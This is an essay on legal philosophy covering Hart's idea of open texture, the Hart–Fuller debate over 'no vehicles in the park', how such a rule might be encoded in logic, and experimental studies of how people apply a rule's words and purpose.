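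The other is indeterminacy of aim. A council that bans vehicles has decided that peace and quiet matter more than letting in cars, buses and motorcycles, but it never thought about electric toy cars, so it has not decided whether peace and quiet matter more than the pleasure children get from them. When the first toy car arrives, somebody has to weigh that pleasure against the quiet. That decision makes the council's aim more definite and, incidentally, settles a question about what "vehicle" means in this rule.

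Hart presented the second handicap as a result of the first, since people don't know what they want in situations they have not imagined. But removing the first would not automatically remove the second. If a machine printed all 1,048,576 combinations, the councillors would still have to decide each one, and most would involve things they had never seen and had no reason to care about.

This is why Hart counted open texture as an advantage. A judge can freeze the meaning of "vehicle" by fixing on a few features of the motor car, as in the three-part definition that included the electric toy and excluded the bicycle. Everyone then knows what the rule covers. But the judge has settled future questions "in advance, but also in the dark", and will have to ban some things that nobody wanted to ban. In the most extreme version, which Hart called the jurists' "heaven of concepts", a word has the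 same meaning in every rule of the legal system. "Vehicle" would then cover the same things in the park, on a road that iron wheels might damage, and in the American statute on taking stolen vehicles across state lines. Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly drew his example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a dispute under that statute over an aeroplane.

Hart thought that flexibility should sometimes give way to certainty, because people need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official. He thought that some legal systems sacrificed too much to certainty and others too little.

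Bix concludes that Hart was making a policy argument about rules, despite his remarks about language. Hart admitted that judges could read every term rigidly, so he had not proved that they must have discretion, but he argued that rigid readings would have bad results. Bix's interpretation seems the best one, and it makes Hart's argument narrower than it first looks. Legislators and programmers can still give "vehicle" a fixed definition, but the argument gives a reason to expect that they will regret some of the results.

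### Formalism and rule-scepticism

Hart used *formalism* for the attitude that disguises or minimises the need for choice once a rule exists. *Rule-scepticism* is the opposite claim, that talk of rules is a myth and law is only what courts decide and what people predict they will decide. He thought both were exaggerations, useful mainly for correcting each other.

Hart had several replies to the sceptic about rules. He argued that without rules there would be no courts, because only rules give a judge's decision more authority than anyone else's. He suspected that many sceptics were disappointed absolutists, who had discovered that rules do not cover everything and concluded that there were no rules. He gave the example of a man who promises to visit a friend and then finds that keeping the promise would mean neglecting someone dangerously ill. The man has a good reason to stay away, and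 nobody could list all such reasons beforehand, but people still have to keep their promises, because "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule."

A better argument for scepticism starts from the fact that a supreme court has the last word. If nobody can overturn its decision, calling the decision wrong may seem empty. Hart answered with the example of a game such as cricket. At first the players apply the scoring rule themselves, with few disputes. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The score is now, in a sense, whatever the scorer says. But if the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, everyone can see the mistake, because the scoring rule has a core that the scorer is supposed to follow. If the only rule were the scorer's own preference, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". A player who announced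 the score in that game could only be predicting the scorer's ruling, whereas a player in cricket applies the same rule as the scorer, but without the scorer's authority.

Hart's answer works only if the core is reasonably large, and he was a little unfair to the realists on this point. Schauer points out that Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, explicitly limited his claims about indeterminacy to litigated cases. Llewellyn said these cases are to disputes as a whole what sleeping sickness is to normal life. Few people would pay a lawyer to argue that a bus is not a vehicle, so anyone who learns law from court reports will see a disproportionate number of penumbral cases.

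Endicott examined later writers who seem to claim that language is completely indeterminate, and found that none of them really holds this view. Their concessions show that they too accept that some cases are plain and others are not. The remaining disagreement is about how many cases are of each kind, and philosophers cannot settle it by analysing the word "vehicle".

### Who chooses, and when

Legislators can handle open texture in several ways, and Hart thought the best one depended on how well they could predict the cases. Sometimes they can decide nearly all the cases in advance. People kill each other in widely varying circumstances, but very few of these make killing acceptable, so a legislature can forbid it and list a few exceptions such as self-defence. It can also fix the side of the road on which people drive, since the choice matters little as long as everyone knows it.

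Some fields vary too much for a legislature to write specific rules in advance. It may want an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work. It can recognise the extremes, such as a price that exploits the public or one so low that no firm would supply the service, but most cases fall between them. So it sets the general standard and delegates the details to an administrative body, which may hold an inquiry into the industry before writing specific rules. The legislature can also delay any penalties until those rules exist, so that firms aren't punished for guessing wrong about what "fair" means.

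Even an expert body could not write out the rules for everyday carelessness. The law of negligence therefore asks people to take *due care*, meaning reasonable precautions against injuring others. Each person judges what is reasonable, and a court may correct them later. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is usually a tiny burden for a driver, but the delay may do serious harm if a man is bleeding to death in the back of the car. Hart described two aims of the law here. People should take precautions that prevent substantial harm, and those precautions should not require sacrificing too much else. Nobody can say in advance how to balance these aims in every case. The drawback is that people may find out what the standard required only after they have fallen short of it.

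Courts fill in such standards case by case, and their decisions guide later judges. A later court can narrow the rule it finds in an earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference, or widen it by dropping a restriction. Hart thought that, despite this freedom, the English system of precedent had produced a vast number of rules as definite as any statutory rule.

### Did Hart mean what Waismann meant?

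Hart cited Waismann's *Verifiability* in an endnote, which suggests that he was applying Waismann's idea to law. Bix thinks the two ideas differ in the kind of surprise involved. Nobody expects Waismann's giant cat, but Hart's legislators merely happened to be thinking about cars and could easily have imagined roller skates or golf carts. Bix also suggests that if a very careful drafter spent hours listing dozens of objects that might turn up in a park and wrote a clause for each, the cases that still caused trouble would be much stranger and would begin to resemble Waismann's.

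They were also interested in different uses of language. Bix notes that if a friend points at a skateboard and says "look at that vehicle", her choice of word is odd but everyone understands her, and no one needs to know exactly what counts as a vehicle. A rule has to guide many people on many occasions, so its exact scope matters and can determine whether someone pays a fine.

Thornton goes further and argues that Hart was describing ordinary vagueness in law, and that the English name caused the confusion. The German name was the "porosity of concepts". Because "open texture" doesn't mention concepts, lawyers could start talking about the open texture of rules, or of law itself, without noticing that they were no longer talking about concepts. Thornton finds that legal scholars are divided between these uses, and that some switch between them.

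The translation may have helped the phrase to spread, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Hart was citing a paper in English that discussed empirical concepts at length, so he could hardly have missed that these were the concepts said to be porous. "Ordinary vagueness" doesn't quite describe Hart's idea either. A toy car differs from a card halfway along a row from green to yellow because it is very like a car in some ways and very unlike one in others, and because part of the doubt comes from not knowing what the council wants. The cat next door raises no doubt about purpose, because someone who reports a cat is not trying to keep a park quiet.

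In a passage that Bix quotes from *The Principles of Linguistic Philosophy*, Waismann himself compared language to a legal system, whose gaps people usually notice and fill only when particular events expose them. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that some concepts have "a nucleus of meaning surrounded by a haze of indeterminacy", which is very close to Hart's core and penumbra. The two men had different purposes and chose very different examples, but Hart seems to have taken the part of Waismann's idea that was useful to him rather than misunderstood it.

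Law may also have an open texture of its own, beyond that of its words. An ambulance that drives into the park to collect an injured child is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether the rule should apply to it. A rule is *defeasible* if its conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger reason defeats it, and Hart's remark about rules that end with "unless" suggests that he thought legal rules were always defeasible. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that he was wrong. Some legal systems let judges add unwritten exceptions, but one that did not would still be a legal system, though perhaps a harsh one. If Schauer is right, whether a rule has unwritten exceptions depends on the powers a legal system gives its judges, not on the nature of rules.

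Endicott gives open texture a much smaller role. Thornton cites Endicott's *Vagueness in Law* (2000) for the view that open texture is irrelevant to law. In the 1997 thesis behind that book, Endicott lists it among about ten sources of indeterminacy and rests his main argument on vagueness, which he thinks lawmakers can never eliminate. His emphasis on vagueness has some merit, because courts regularly deal with borderline cases but never with cases like Waismann's giant cat.

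Yet the thesis opens with an example that is hard to describe as vagueness. A regulation in Ontario forbade people in certain areas to catch or keep a bullfrog unless its tibia, the shin bone, was at least five centimetres long. The drafters had given a number instead of a vague phrase like "large bullfrog". Endicott asks what happens if one tibia is longer than five centimetres and the other is shorter, or if a rare growth has pushed the bone over the limit. A curved tibia might measure four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. Moving the limit to six centimetres would raise the same questions about slightly bigger frogs, because the drafters had pictured a frog with straight, healthy and equal legs.

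## The Hart–Fuller exchange over vehicles in the park

Hart assumed that the park rule covers an ordinary car and confined his arguments to things like toy cars and roller skates. Lon Fuller challenged that assumption in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply that the *Harvard Law Review* printed back to back with Hart's paper. He argued that nobody can apply a rule even to its plainest cases without some idea of what the rule is for.

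Much of the exchange concerned whether an evil law, such as a Nazi statute, is still law. Hart used the park rule because he needed an example of applying the law without judging what the law ought to be, and applying the rule to a car seemed to be one. Schauer finds the example rather loosely connected to the debate over evil laws, and discusses it largely on its own.

### The truck, the sleeper and the half-finished sentence

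Fuller began by restating Hart's position more strictly than Hart had. In this version, interpreting a rule mostly means working out what its individual words refer to, and each word has standard instances that stay the same in every context. A judge can apply "vehicle" to those instances without asking why the council made the rule, and needs to consider its purpose only in doubtful cases, such as a tricycle.

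Fuller replied to Hart by imagining that local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it would be an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belonged to the core or the penumbra, but did not answer. A working truck seems to be a standard vehicle, yet keeping the memorial out would not make the park quieter or safer for walkers, the two aims he suggested the rule might have.

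Fuller's next example was a statute that fines anyone five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The statute brings to mind a drunk who sprawls across a bench and snores while tired passengers stand. Two men come before the judge. One was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and the arresting officer found him sitting upright and heard him snoring gently. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge would be unfaithful to the law if he freed the passenger and fined the man with the blanket, even though only the passenger had slept. He clearly expected the answer to be no. The judge could take "sleep" in this statute to cover anyone who beds down in the station for the night, or who gives every sign of doing so.

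Fuller also offered an incomplete sentence: "All improvements must be promptly reported to …". He thought that "improvement" had almost as little meaning in it as the symbol X. The sentence is about patients if it ends with "the head nurse", and about buildings if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority". If it ends with "the Dean of the Graduate Division", readers cannot tell what it is about, because they cannot think why a dean would want such reports. "The Principal of the School" makes it a little clearer, and a committee on relations with the parents of primary-school children makes it entirely clear.

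Even if readers know that the rule belongs to a school, the improvement could be the teacher's or the pupil's. Fuller argued that they settle on the pupil's because they ask what good the rule is supposed to do. The meanings of the other words also depend on the answer. An improvement must be something that someone could report, and what counts as a report (a note, a visit to the office, an entry in a hospital record) depends on why anyone wants the information.

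### Testing the argument

Put in order, Fuller's argument runs roughly like this:

1. People make rules in order to achieve something.
2. A word in a rule has no definite meaning until the reader has some idea of what the rule is meant to achieve, as "improvement" shows.
3. When a rule seems to apply without any thought of its purpose, as with a car in the park, that is only because the case falls within every purpose the rule could plausibly have.
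4. When a case falls outside those purposes, as with the truck, the ordinary meaning of the word does not settle it.
5. So nobody can apply a rule, even in its core, without its purpose.

Hardly anyone would dispute the opening premise, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. A council may have a purpose for a rule without wanting everyone who applies the rule to consider that purpose. A university might set a deadline of noon on Friday so that nobody has to discuss why essays should arrive on time.

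Fuller's claim about meaning rests on an unusual word, "improvement". An improvement is always an improvement in something, and his half-sentence leaves out what. If it began "All fires must be promptly reported to …", readers would know what to report without knowing whom to tell. Fuller is surely right that people use purposes to choose between possible meanings, as his example of the teacher and the pupil shows. But his conclusion follows only if every word in every rule works like "improvement".

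Fuller traced Hart's mistake to a "pointer theory of meaning", on which words stand for things whatever the speaker's purpose. Schauer replies that Hart held no such theory, and that meaning cannot come entirely from the occasion on which somebody speaks, because people constantly understand sentences they have never seen or heard before. He knows nothing about corporate insolvency, yet at first reading he would understand more of a New Zealand statute on it than of a French-language provision on freedom of expression, a subject he knows much better. If understanding depended mainly on knowing the subject and its purposes, he would understand more of the French provision.

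Fuller and Hart explain easy cases differently. Fuller wrote that whether a council wants quiet or safety, we know "without thinking" that it must exclude a noisy car. Hart can explain the same reaction by saying that a car is a vehicle. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a case where the word clearly applies but the possible purposes lead to different results, such as a silent electric car moving slowly along the path. A council that wants only quiet has no reason to exclude it, but one worried about small children does. A driver who doesn't know which purpose the council had can still tell that the sign applies to the car. Schauer gives a similar example of a man in a pickup truck, with his family and a picnic, who sees the sign and turns round.

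Fuller could answer that the driver relies on a purpose without noticing. Experimenters have since tested how ordinary people read such rules. Whatever their results, the purposes Fuller mentioned cannot be the whole explanation. A brass band disturbs the quiet and a hard-hit cricket ball endangers people out walking, but a rule against vehicles covers neither. Something has to distinguish vehicles from other noisy and dangerous things in a park, and the obvious candidate is the word "vehicle".

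The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha came to think that Fuller had a better case than he made. In a 2010 review for Jotwell, Tamanaha noted that bicycles easily meet a standard definition of "vehicle", a means of conveyance for people or goods, yet Hart placed them in the penumbra. Tamanaha thinks Hart did this because he knew that some parks are for quiet walks and others for more active use, and so had a purpose in mind while believing he was thinking only about language. Baby strollers meet the definition too, but it would never occur to a police officer that the rule bans them, because people take a rule's purpose into account without noticing that it conflicts with the definition.

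A reader had already objected to this line of argument in the comments on Tamanaha's *Revisting Hart v. Fuller* (2008), arguing that dictionary definitions only approximate how people use a word. The reader said that if you told a woman with a stroller that you liked her vehicle, she would think you meant her car, even if she had parked it far away. Tamanaha answered that anyone would agree, if asked, that a bicycle is a vehicle, and that judges do consult dictionaries. The reader seems to be right about strollers, but bicycles are a less clear case. Even if Tamanaha is right about both, he has shown only that purposes help to decide where the core ends, not that a judge needs to know the rule's purpose to place a car inside it.

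Another reply is that people do need to grasp something before they can apply a rule, but that grasping it is not interpretation. As *The Complexity of Easy Cases* recounts, the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor drew on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules to argue that an easy case requires only understanding the law. This helps Hart, provided that people can understand a rule without knowing its purpose, which Fuller denied.

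### A truck and a bed of poppies

Fuller's remaining claim is that the word "vehicle" doesn't settle the case of the truck. Schauer thinks the example works only because the word does apply. Suppose the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial. Nobody would have cited the rule against them, and Fuller would have had no example. The truck is troubling because it is plainly a vehicle and there seems to be no good reason to keep it out. People can feel that conflict only if "vehicle" has a meaning that doesn't depend on what would be sensible in this park.

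Schauer concedes that the truck is not an ideal example, because a thing may have to be able to move to count as a vehicle. A bronzed tank with its wheels welded in place may not be one, and a truck bolted to a pedestal might be a borderline case. He thinks the objection is weak, since people talk about "disabled vehicles" without contradiction, but it lets Hart's defenders avoid the conflict by saying that the memorial was never a vehicle.

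The station is a clearer example because sleep is a physiological state, and the passenger was asleep. People stretch the word to other things, such as a computer that has "gone to sleep", but they rarely deny that someone who is physiologically asleep is sleeping. So the passenger broke the rule as written, and fining him would be silly. Fuller wanted to say that he had not "slept" in the sense of this statute. Schauer's description is simpler, and it also explains why anyone wants to spare him the fine.

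Schauer also defends Hart against the charge of reading rules one word at a time. Hart happened to choose a rule in which a single word causes the difficulty, but he claimed that the language of a rule as a whole has some clear applications, and sentences can have clear applications just as words can.

Hart anticipated part of Fuller's case in his own paper. He considered an "invitation" to count the purposes that guide judges in doubtful cases as part of the rule itself, so that judges who rely on them discover law rather than make it. He admitted that he could not refute this, because it was a proposal about how to use the word "rule", but he gave two reasons for declining it. The first was that it is less mysterious to say that laws are incomplete and that judges fill the gaps with social aims in mind. He also feared that the proposal would make every question look like a question of the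 penumbra, always open to reconsideration, when "there must first be lines" for there to be borderlines.

Schauer reports that Hart later conceded, in the preface to a 1983 collection of his essays, that a legal system could draw the line between core and penumbra by purpose or intention as well as by language. Under such a system the truck might be outside the rule. On Schauer's reading, Hart and Fuller still disagreed about whether law must work this way, as Fuller thought, or merely can. They also seem to have disagreed about how often judges draw the line this way.

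### When the words are clear and the result is poor

Once we accept that the truck is a vehicle and that the passenger slept, the remaining question is how far a legal system should follow the words of its rules when doing so produces a bad result. Courts had faced this question long before Hart and Fuller did.

In the New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), sixteen-year-old Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing a will that favoured Elmer. The court admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. It refused to let him inherit, reasoning that the legislators could never have intended such a result and that the common law does not let people profit from their own crimes. Judge Gray dissented, arguing that the legislature had laid down exactly how a will could be revoked, that nobody had revoked this one, and that taking away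 Elmer's inheritance would add a punishment to the one he was already serving.

In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute that punished anyone who "knowingly and wilfully" obstructed the mail or its carrier. Kirby, a Kentucky sheriff, had boarded a steamboat and arrested a mail carrier on a murder warrant. The court held that he had committed no offence, partly because it read the statute's words as not covering lawful acts that unavoidably cause a short delay. It also held that judges should read general terms so as to avoid absurd results, and it approved an old ruling that a Bologna law against drawing blood in the streets did not apply to a surgeon who bled a man who had collapsed in a fit.

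These decisions make Fuller's approach look like common sense, but other courts have decided the opposite way. Woerner's *Self-Made Heirship Through Murder* treats *Riggs* as the first and leading American decision against letting killers inherit, and notes authorities on both sides. Schauer adds two Supreme Court cases. In 1985 the Court enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. In 1978 it enforced the Endangered Species Act to protect the home of the snail darter, a three-inch fish, while conceding that this would sacrifice millions of dollars and a great public benefit.

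A judge who follows the words of a rule to a bad result can be acting reasonably. Schauer argues that a legal system may refuse to let judges, officials and police officers adjust rules to fit their own idea of the best outcome, since they may be wrong about it. The system then accepts some bad results in order to deny them that power. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the rules produce bad results and how far people trust those who would correct them, so the answer could reasonably differ between a tax office and a family court.

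Fuller himself saw the danger in interpreting a statute by its purpose. He imagined a judge who reads a statute against selling absinthe, decides that its purpose is to promote health, believes absinthe is wholesome, and concludes that the statute requires everyone to sell and drink it. To rule this out, he appealed to the statute's "structure", roughly how its parts fit with one another and with other rules. A judge may be creative within that structure but may not go beyond it. Fuller admitted that the idea was less clear than he would have liked and that structure has a penumbra of its own.

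He also recognised that enforcing a law's purpose can be more oppressive than enforcing its words. Suppose a religious community passes a statute forbidding golf on Sundays to fill its churches. An unbeliever may find this a nuisance, much like a power failure that stops the streetcar to the golf course. A statute that made him go to church and recite prayers might have the same purpose, but it would be an affront to his dignity. A judge who was too eager to read the golf statute in light of its purpose would make it more like the statute compelling worship.

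### Undetermined terms and unwelcome verdicts

A programmer who encodes the park rule faces two problems that need different repairs. Nothing settles whether a child's scooter is a vehicle, so the program has no line that makes Vehicle(scooter) true or false. The memorial truck is clearly a vehicle, and the program correctly derives Violation(truck) from Vehicle(truck) and InPark(truck), but the verdict seems wrong. An ambulance that comes for an injured child raises the same problem. Schauer draws a similar distinction between linguistic open texture, where it is unclear whether a word applies, and legal open texture, where the word applies but the law gives a result that seems wrong.

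A better definition can settle some cases like the scooter's, but not the truck's, because the truck is a vehicle under any sensible definition.

The programmer could define vehicles so as to leave out memorials, and the program would then let the truck in. But suppose another bylaw orders owners to drain the fuel from any vehicle on public display. If both rules use the same predicate, the redefinition also lets the memorial keep a full tank of petrol. It is safer to leave the definition alone and write an exception into the park rule:

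> For every x, if Vehicle(x) and InPark(x) and not Memorial(x) and not OnEmergencyCall(x), then Violation(x).

In classical logic, the exception has to be written into the rule like this. If the programmer kept the old rule and added a separate one that memorials are not violations, the program could prove both that the truck is a violation and that it isn't. Logics for defeasible rules avoid this contradiction by letting an exception defeat the general conclusion.

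The list of exceptions is also likely to grow. In *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999), the legal scholar Pierre Schlag mentions ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs among the many variations that lawyers have added to Hart's example. Each exception brings in a new term that may itself be unclear. If the rule exempts memorials, for example, somebody may park a rusty van on the grass and call it a memorial.

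Exceptions can only remove cases from a rule, so they cannot bring in the man with the blanket. He had not slept, so the statute as written does not cover him, though he was doing what it seems meant to prevent. To make him liable to the fine, a programmer would have to replace Sleeps(x) with a wider predicate, such as SettlesForTheNight(x). This would suit Fuller's judge, but it would also punish a man for something the statute did not mention, which is much harder to defend than sparing a passenger who nodded off.

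### What a programmer would have to supply

If Hart is right, a programmer can encode the core without stating any purpose. The program needs one set of conditions sufficient for being a vehicle, which would cover cars, buses and motorcycles, and another sufficient for not being one, which would cover pedestrians and flower beds. A person decides any case that meets neither set, and may well consider what the council wanted. The program must also allow exceptions, since Hart held in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that a rule can end with "unless".

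Fuller's view asks for a good deal more. As a rough attempt, the programmer could add a condition to the rule:

> For every x, if Vehicle(x) and InPark(x) and excluding x would serve the rule's purpose, then Violation(x).

Somebody now has to specify the rule's purpose, because the text does not state one. If there are several purposes, somebody has to rank them, because quiet and safety lead to different results for the silent electric car. The program must also predict what excluding a particular object would achieve, and it needs a limit like Fuller's "structure", or it may conclude that absinthe is compulsory. The purposes are themselves stated in words such as "quiet" and "safe", which are no easier to define than "vehicle" and probably harder. Even this formula may understate what Fuller wanted, since it still treats Vehicle(x) as a separate test with its own meaning. If a word gets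 its meaning from the purpose of the rule it appears in, the park bylaw and the fuel bylaw need different predicates, even though both use the word "vehicle".

The two views differ less in everyday cases. Fuller allowed that some cases fall under a rule however one states its aim, and a programmer could store the answers to those cases in advance. A family car by the duck pond would be a violation on either view. But on Hart's view, the entry Vehicle(car) remains true whatever anyone does with the car, and a judge or council that wants to let it in has to make an exception. On Fuller's view, the stored answer holds only in ordinary circumstances. If the town puts the same car on a plinth to commemorate the factory that built it, somebody has to notice that the case has changed, even though the program's inputs are the same as before.

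## Experiments on how people apply a rule's words

Hart counted on every reader to agree that a car is a vehicle, and Fuller counted on every reader to let the dozing passenger go. Researchers have since put cases like these to thousands of people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) reviews much of this work. In some experiments, participants judge whether a person broke a rule, and in others they judge whether a word such as "vehicle" applies to an object. These judgments can differ, since someone may think that the memorial truck is a vehicle and still deny that the veterans broke the rule.

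### New shoes and muddy feet

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested whether people follow a rule's words or its purpose by varying the two separately. In one of their examples, the owner of a flat forbids shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots violates both the rule's words and its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with clean feet violates neither. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates only the words, and a visitor with muddy bare feet violates only the purpose. Researchers now give the same kind of case to language models, as in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025).

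The 200 volunteers, most of them Brazilian, judged cases under four rules, on shoes, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. They found a violation about 62% of the time when someone had broken only the words, and about 22% of the time when someone had defeated only the purpose. Among the 98 who had some legal training, the figures were 58% and 25%. If ordinary people thought about rules as Fuller did, they should have found violations more often in cases that defeated only the purpose, such as muddy feet, than in cases that broke only the words, such as new shoes. Still, participants found no violation in more than a third of their judgements of cases where someone had broken only the words.

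The park rule was the one exception to the pattern. The researchers had used a toy car as the case that was meant to break the rule's words but not its purpose, but most participants did not think the words covered it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since Hart had put toy cars in the penumbra.

In another experiment, the same researchers described a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one runs about barking, so that customers won't have to put up with such nuisances. They asked 272 volunteers whether various later customers broke the rule. The volunteers also rated, from 1 to 7, how clearly each case involved a dog and how much it bothered people.

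| What the customer brought | Said the rule was broken | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Quiet dog in a handbag | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Stuffed dead dog | 44% | 4.99 | 3.09 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

Here too, the rule's words seem to matter more than its purpose. The quiet dog hardly bothered anyone, yet nine people in ten said that it broke the rule. Only about a quarter said that the robot broke it, although the robot was nearly as annoying as the misbehaved dog.

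Participants rated the guide dog the clearest example of a dog, and no more of a nuisance than the dog in the handbag, but the share who found a violation fell from 90% to 48%. Neither the word "dog" nor the owner's stated purpose for the rule explains the drop. Many people probably assumed an exception for customers who need their dogs, as Hart's remark about rules ending in "unless" would suggest, but the experiment did not test this.

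### Asking about blame

In both experiments, participants answered questions about the words and the purpose alongside the question about the rule, which may have influenced their verdicts. The researchers then gave 175 new volunteers only one kind of question each, about cases drawn from a set of 24 doubtful ones. In one, Congress responds to a fatal accident by forbidding drivers to send text messages. Felipe dictates a message to his phone while driving, and crashes. Some participants judged whether he broke the law, others whether he sent a text message while driving, and others whether he was morally to blame.

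Across the 24 cases, verdicts on the rule had a correlation of 0.55 with judgements about the words and 0.61 with judgements about blame. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Blame therefore mattered about as much as the words. This is consistent with Hart's view, because he never said that words settle doubtful cases.

The results of a last experiment, with 364 people, fit his view less well. It used clear cases again. All the participants judged whether a person had broken the rule, but only half were also asked whether the person was morally to blame. Those not asked about blame agreed equally weakly that the rule had been broken in both kinds of case, with averages of 3.46 out of 7 when someone had broken only the words and 3.54 when someone had defeated only the purpose. Among those asked about blame, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45, so people relied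 on the words when they could express their moral reaction separately.

The researchers point out that their results fit two explanations. Purpose may be part of what people mean by a rule, alongside its words. Or people may think that only the words matter, but say "he didn't break the rule" when they mean that nobody should punish him. A defender of Hart would prefer the second explanation, which is somewhat plausible because a survey that offers only "broke the rule" and "didn't break the rule" gives participants no way to say "guilty, but let him off".

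Blame is also a poor substitute for purpose in some cases. An ambulance driver who crosses the park may add to the danger the council wanted to prevent, but no one would blame the driver. The researchers chose cases in which blame and purpose supported the same verdict, so we cannot tell from the later experiments which of them people were responding to.

### Fifteen countries

Participants in these studies were mostly Brazilian and answered in Portuguese, so the results might have reflected Brazilian legal culture. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of studies with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. In one scenario, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver whose breath shows a trace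 of alcohol. One driver has used a mouthwash that contains alcohol, which violates only the law's wording. Another has taken ecstasy, which the breathalyser doesn't detect, and violates only the law's purpose.

In every country studied, both the rule's words and its purpose affected participants' verdicts. The words generally had more influence, though how much more varied by country. People with legal expertise relied on the words more than lay people did, a difference that had not appeared in the smaller Brazilian experiment.

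Lay people also moved towards the words when the researchers encouraged them to coordinate with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that financial incentives can produce this effect, citing the 2022 study and a 2025 study by Bystranowski, Hannikainen and Tobia. Hannikainen and colleagues explain the effect by treating a rule's literal meaning as a *focal point*, an option people can expect each other to choose without discussing it. For example, two wardens at opposite gates may want to treat visitors alike but be unable to speak to each other. Each knows the sign's wording, but may have no idea how the other would balance quiet against children's pleasure. Schauer defended literal readings partly because officials may be wrong about what is best, but the wardens have a reason to read the sign literally even if both have excellent judgement, because they may still disagree.

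Other studies in the encyclopedia's review found that children, too, respond to both a rule's words and its purpose. When people decide whether someone broke a rule, morally good purposes influence them much more than bad ones, and purpose has more influence when they have to answer quickly. The greater influence of good purposes is closer to what Fuller would have expected than to Hart's view that a judge could apply a law intelligently in the service of an evil aim.

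### Canoes, golf carts and crutches

These experiments all concern rules, but Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked about the word "vehicle" by itself. The participants included 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 lay people. Tobia randomly divided each population into three groups, one of which answered "yes" or "no" to questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" for 25 items.

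Every judge in this group said that buses, trucks and ambulances were vehicles. About 90% of people said the same of a golf cart. Judges, law students and lay people each split roughly in half over canoes, and there was also substantial disagreement about skateboards. Only 8.3% of the judges counted a pair of crutches as a vehicle, which is probably two or three people, since each group contained about a third of the 96 judges. About 5% of the lay participants denied that "a vehicle" was a vehicle, so figures this low may mostly reflect careless clicking.

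Legal training hardly changed these answers, and years as a judge did not seem to affect how people classified items such as a canoe. The sample of judges is a little weak, because Tobia wrote to about 700 and most did not take part, but the three populations gave strikingly similar answers.

The results fit Hart's general picture of plain cases surrounded by doubtful ones, but not his examples. Most people told Tobia that bicycles and aeroplanes are vehicles and that roller skates and toy cars are not, though Hart had put all four in the penumbra. The answers about bicycles support Tamanaha's claim that people would call a bicycle a vehicle if asked. They also suggest that the doubt about bicycles in the park comes largely from the setting. A person can be sure that a bicycle is a vehicle but unsure whether a "no vehicles" sign is meant to cover it.

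### Dictionaries and newspapers

Judges who don't want to rely only on their own sense of a word often look it up in a dictionary. Some also search a *corpus*, a large collection of texts, to see how people commonly use the word. A programmer who had to decide which things satisfy Vehicle(x) might well do the same. Tobia used the other two groups to test how well these methods work.

Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. The dictionary group read that an ailac is "a means of carrying or transporting something" or "an agent of transmission". The corpus group read a list of words that often appear near "vehicle" in news reports, such as "electric", "motor" and "parking", and some sentences from the reports. Both groups then decided which of the 25 items were ailacs.

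The corpus made people too strict about what counts as a vehicle. Only 68% of the judges who used it accepted a bus, and about 81% rejected an aeroplane. The dictionary had the opposite effect, with 32.3% of its users accepting crutches and most accepting a carrier that holds a baby against a parent's shoulder.

Tobia suspected that the corpus was good at picking out *prototypical* vehicles, the ones that come to mind first. In another experiment, 82 people rated how far they agreed that each of ten items was "a prototypical vehicle" and that it was "technically a vehicle". The corpus verdicts correlated at 0.93 with the "prototypical" ratings, and the dictionary verdicts correlated at 0.95 with the "technically" ratings. Reporters seldom call a horse-drawn carriage a vehicle, even though readers know that it is one. Tobia calls it a fallacy to conclude that a use lies outside a word's ordinary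 meaning because it does not appear in a corpus.

Each method's error rate depends on which answers count as correct, and Tobia considered several cutoffs for this without endorsing any. If an item counts as a vehicle whenever more than half of people call it one, the judges' average error was 30.3% with the corpus and 29.9% with the dictionary. If 90% of people must agree, the figures become 20.5% and 50.8%. The dictionary's error rises because the stricter cutoff excludes disputed items that people using the dictionary still include. The two methods therefore look equally good or very unequal depending on the cutoff, and nobody has a strong argument for a particular one. Both methods also produced substantial errors in a further experiment with 2,835 people and ten words, including "weapon", "labor" and "furniture".

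Lee and Mouritsen, who had proposed using corpora in this way, replied in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that the design ignored the grammar and setting in which a word appears, and that the corpus test itself was flawed. They have a point about context. Tobia recognised that "any and all vehicles" might cover a bicycle where "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" might not, and a yes-or-no question about a single noun cannot show that difference. But a list of neighbouring words taken from news reports has the same problem.

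### What a majority cannot settle

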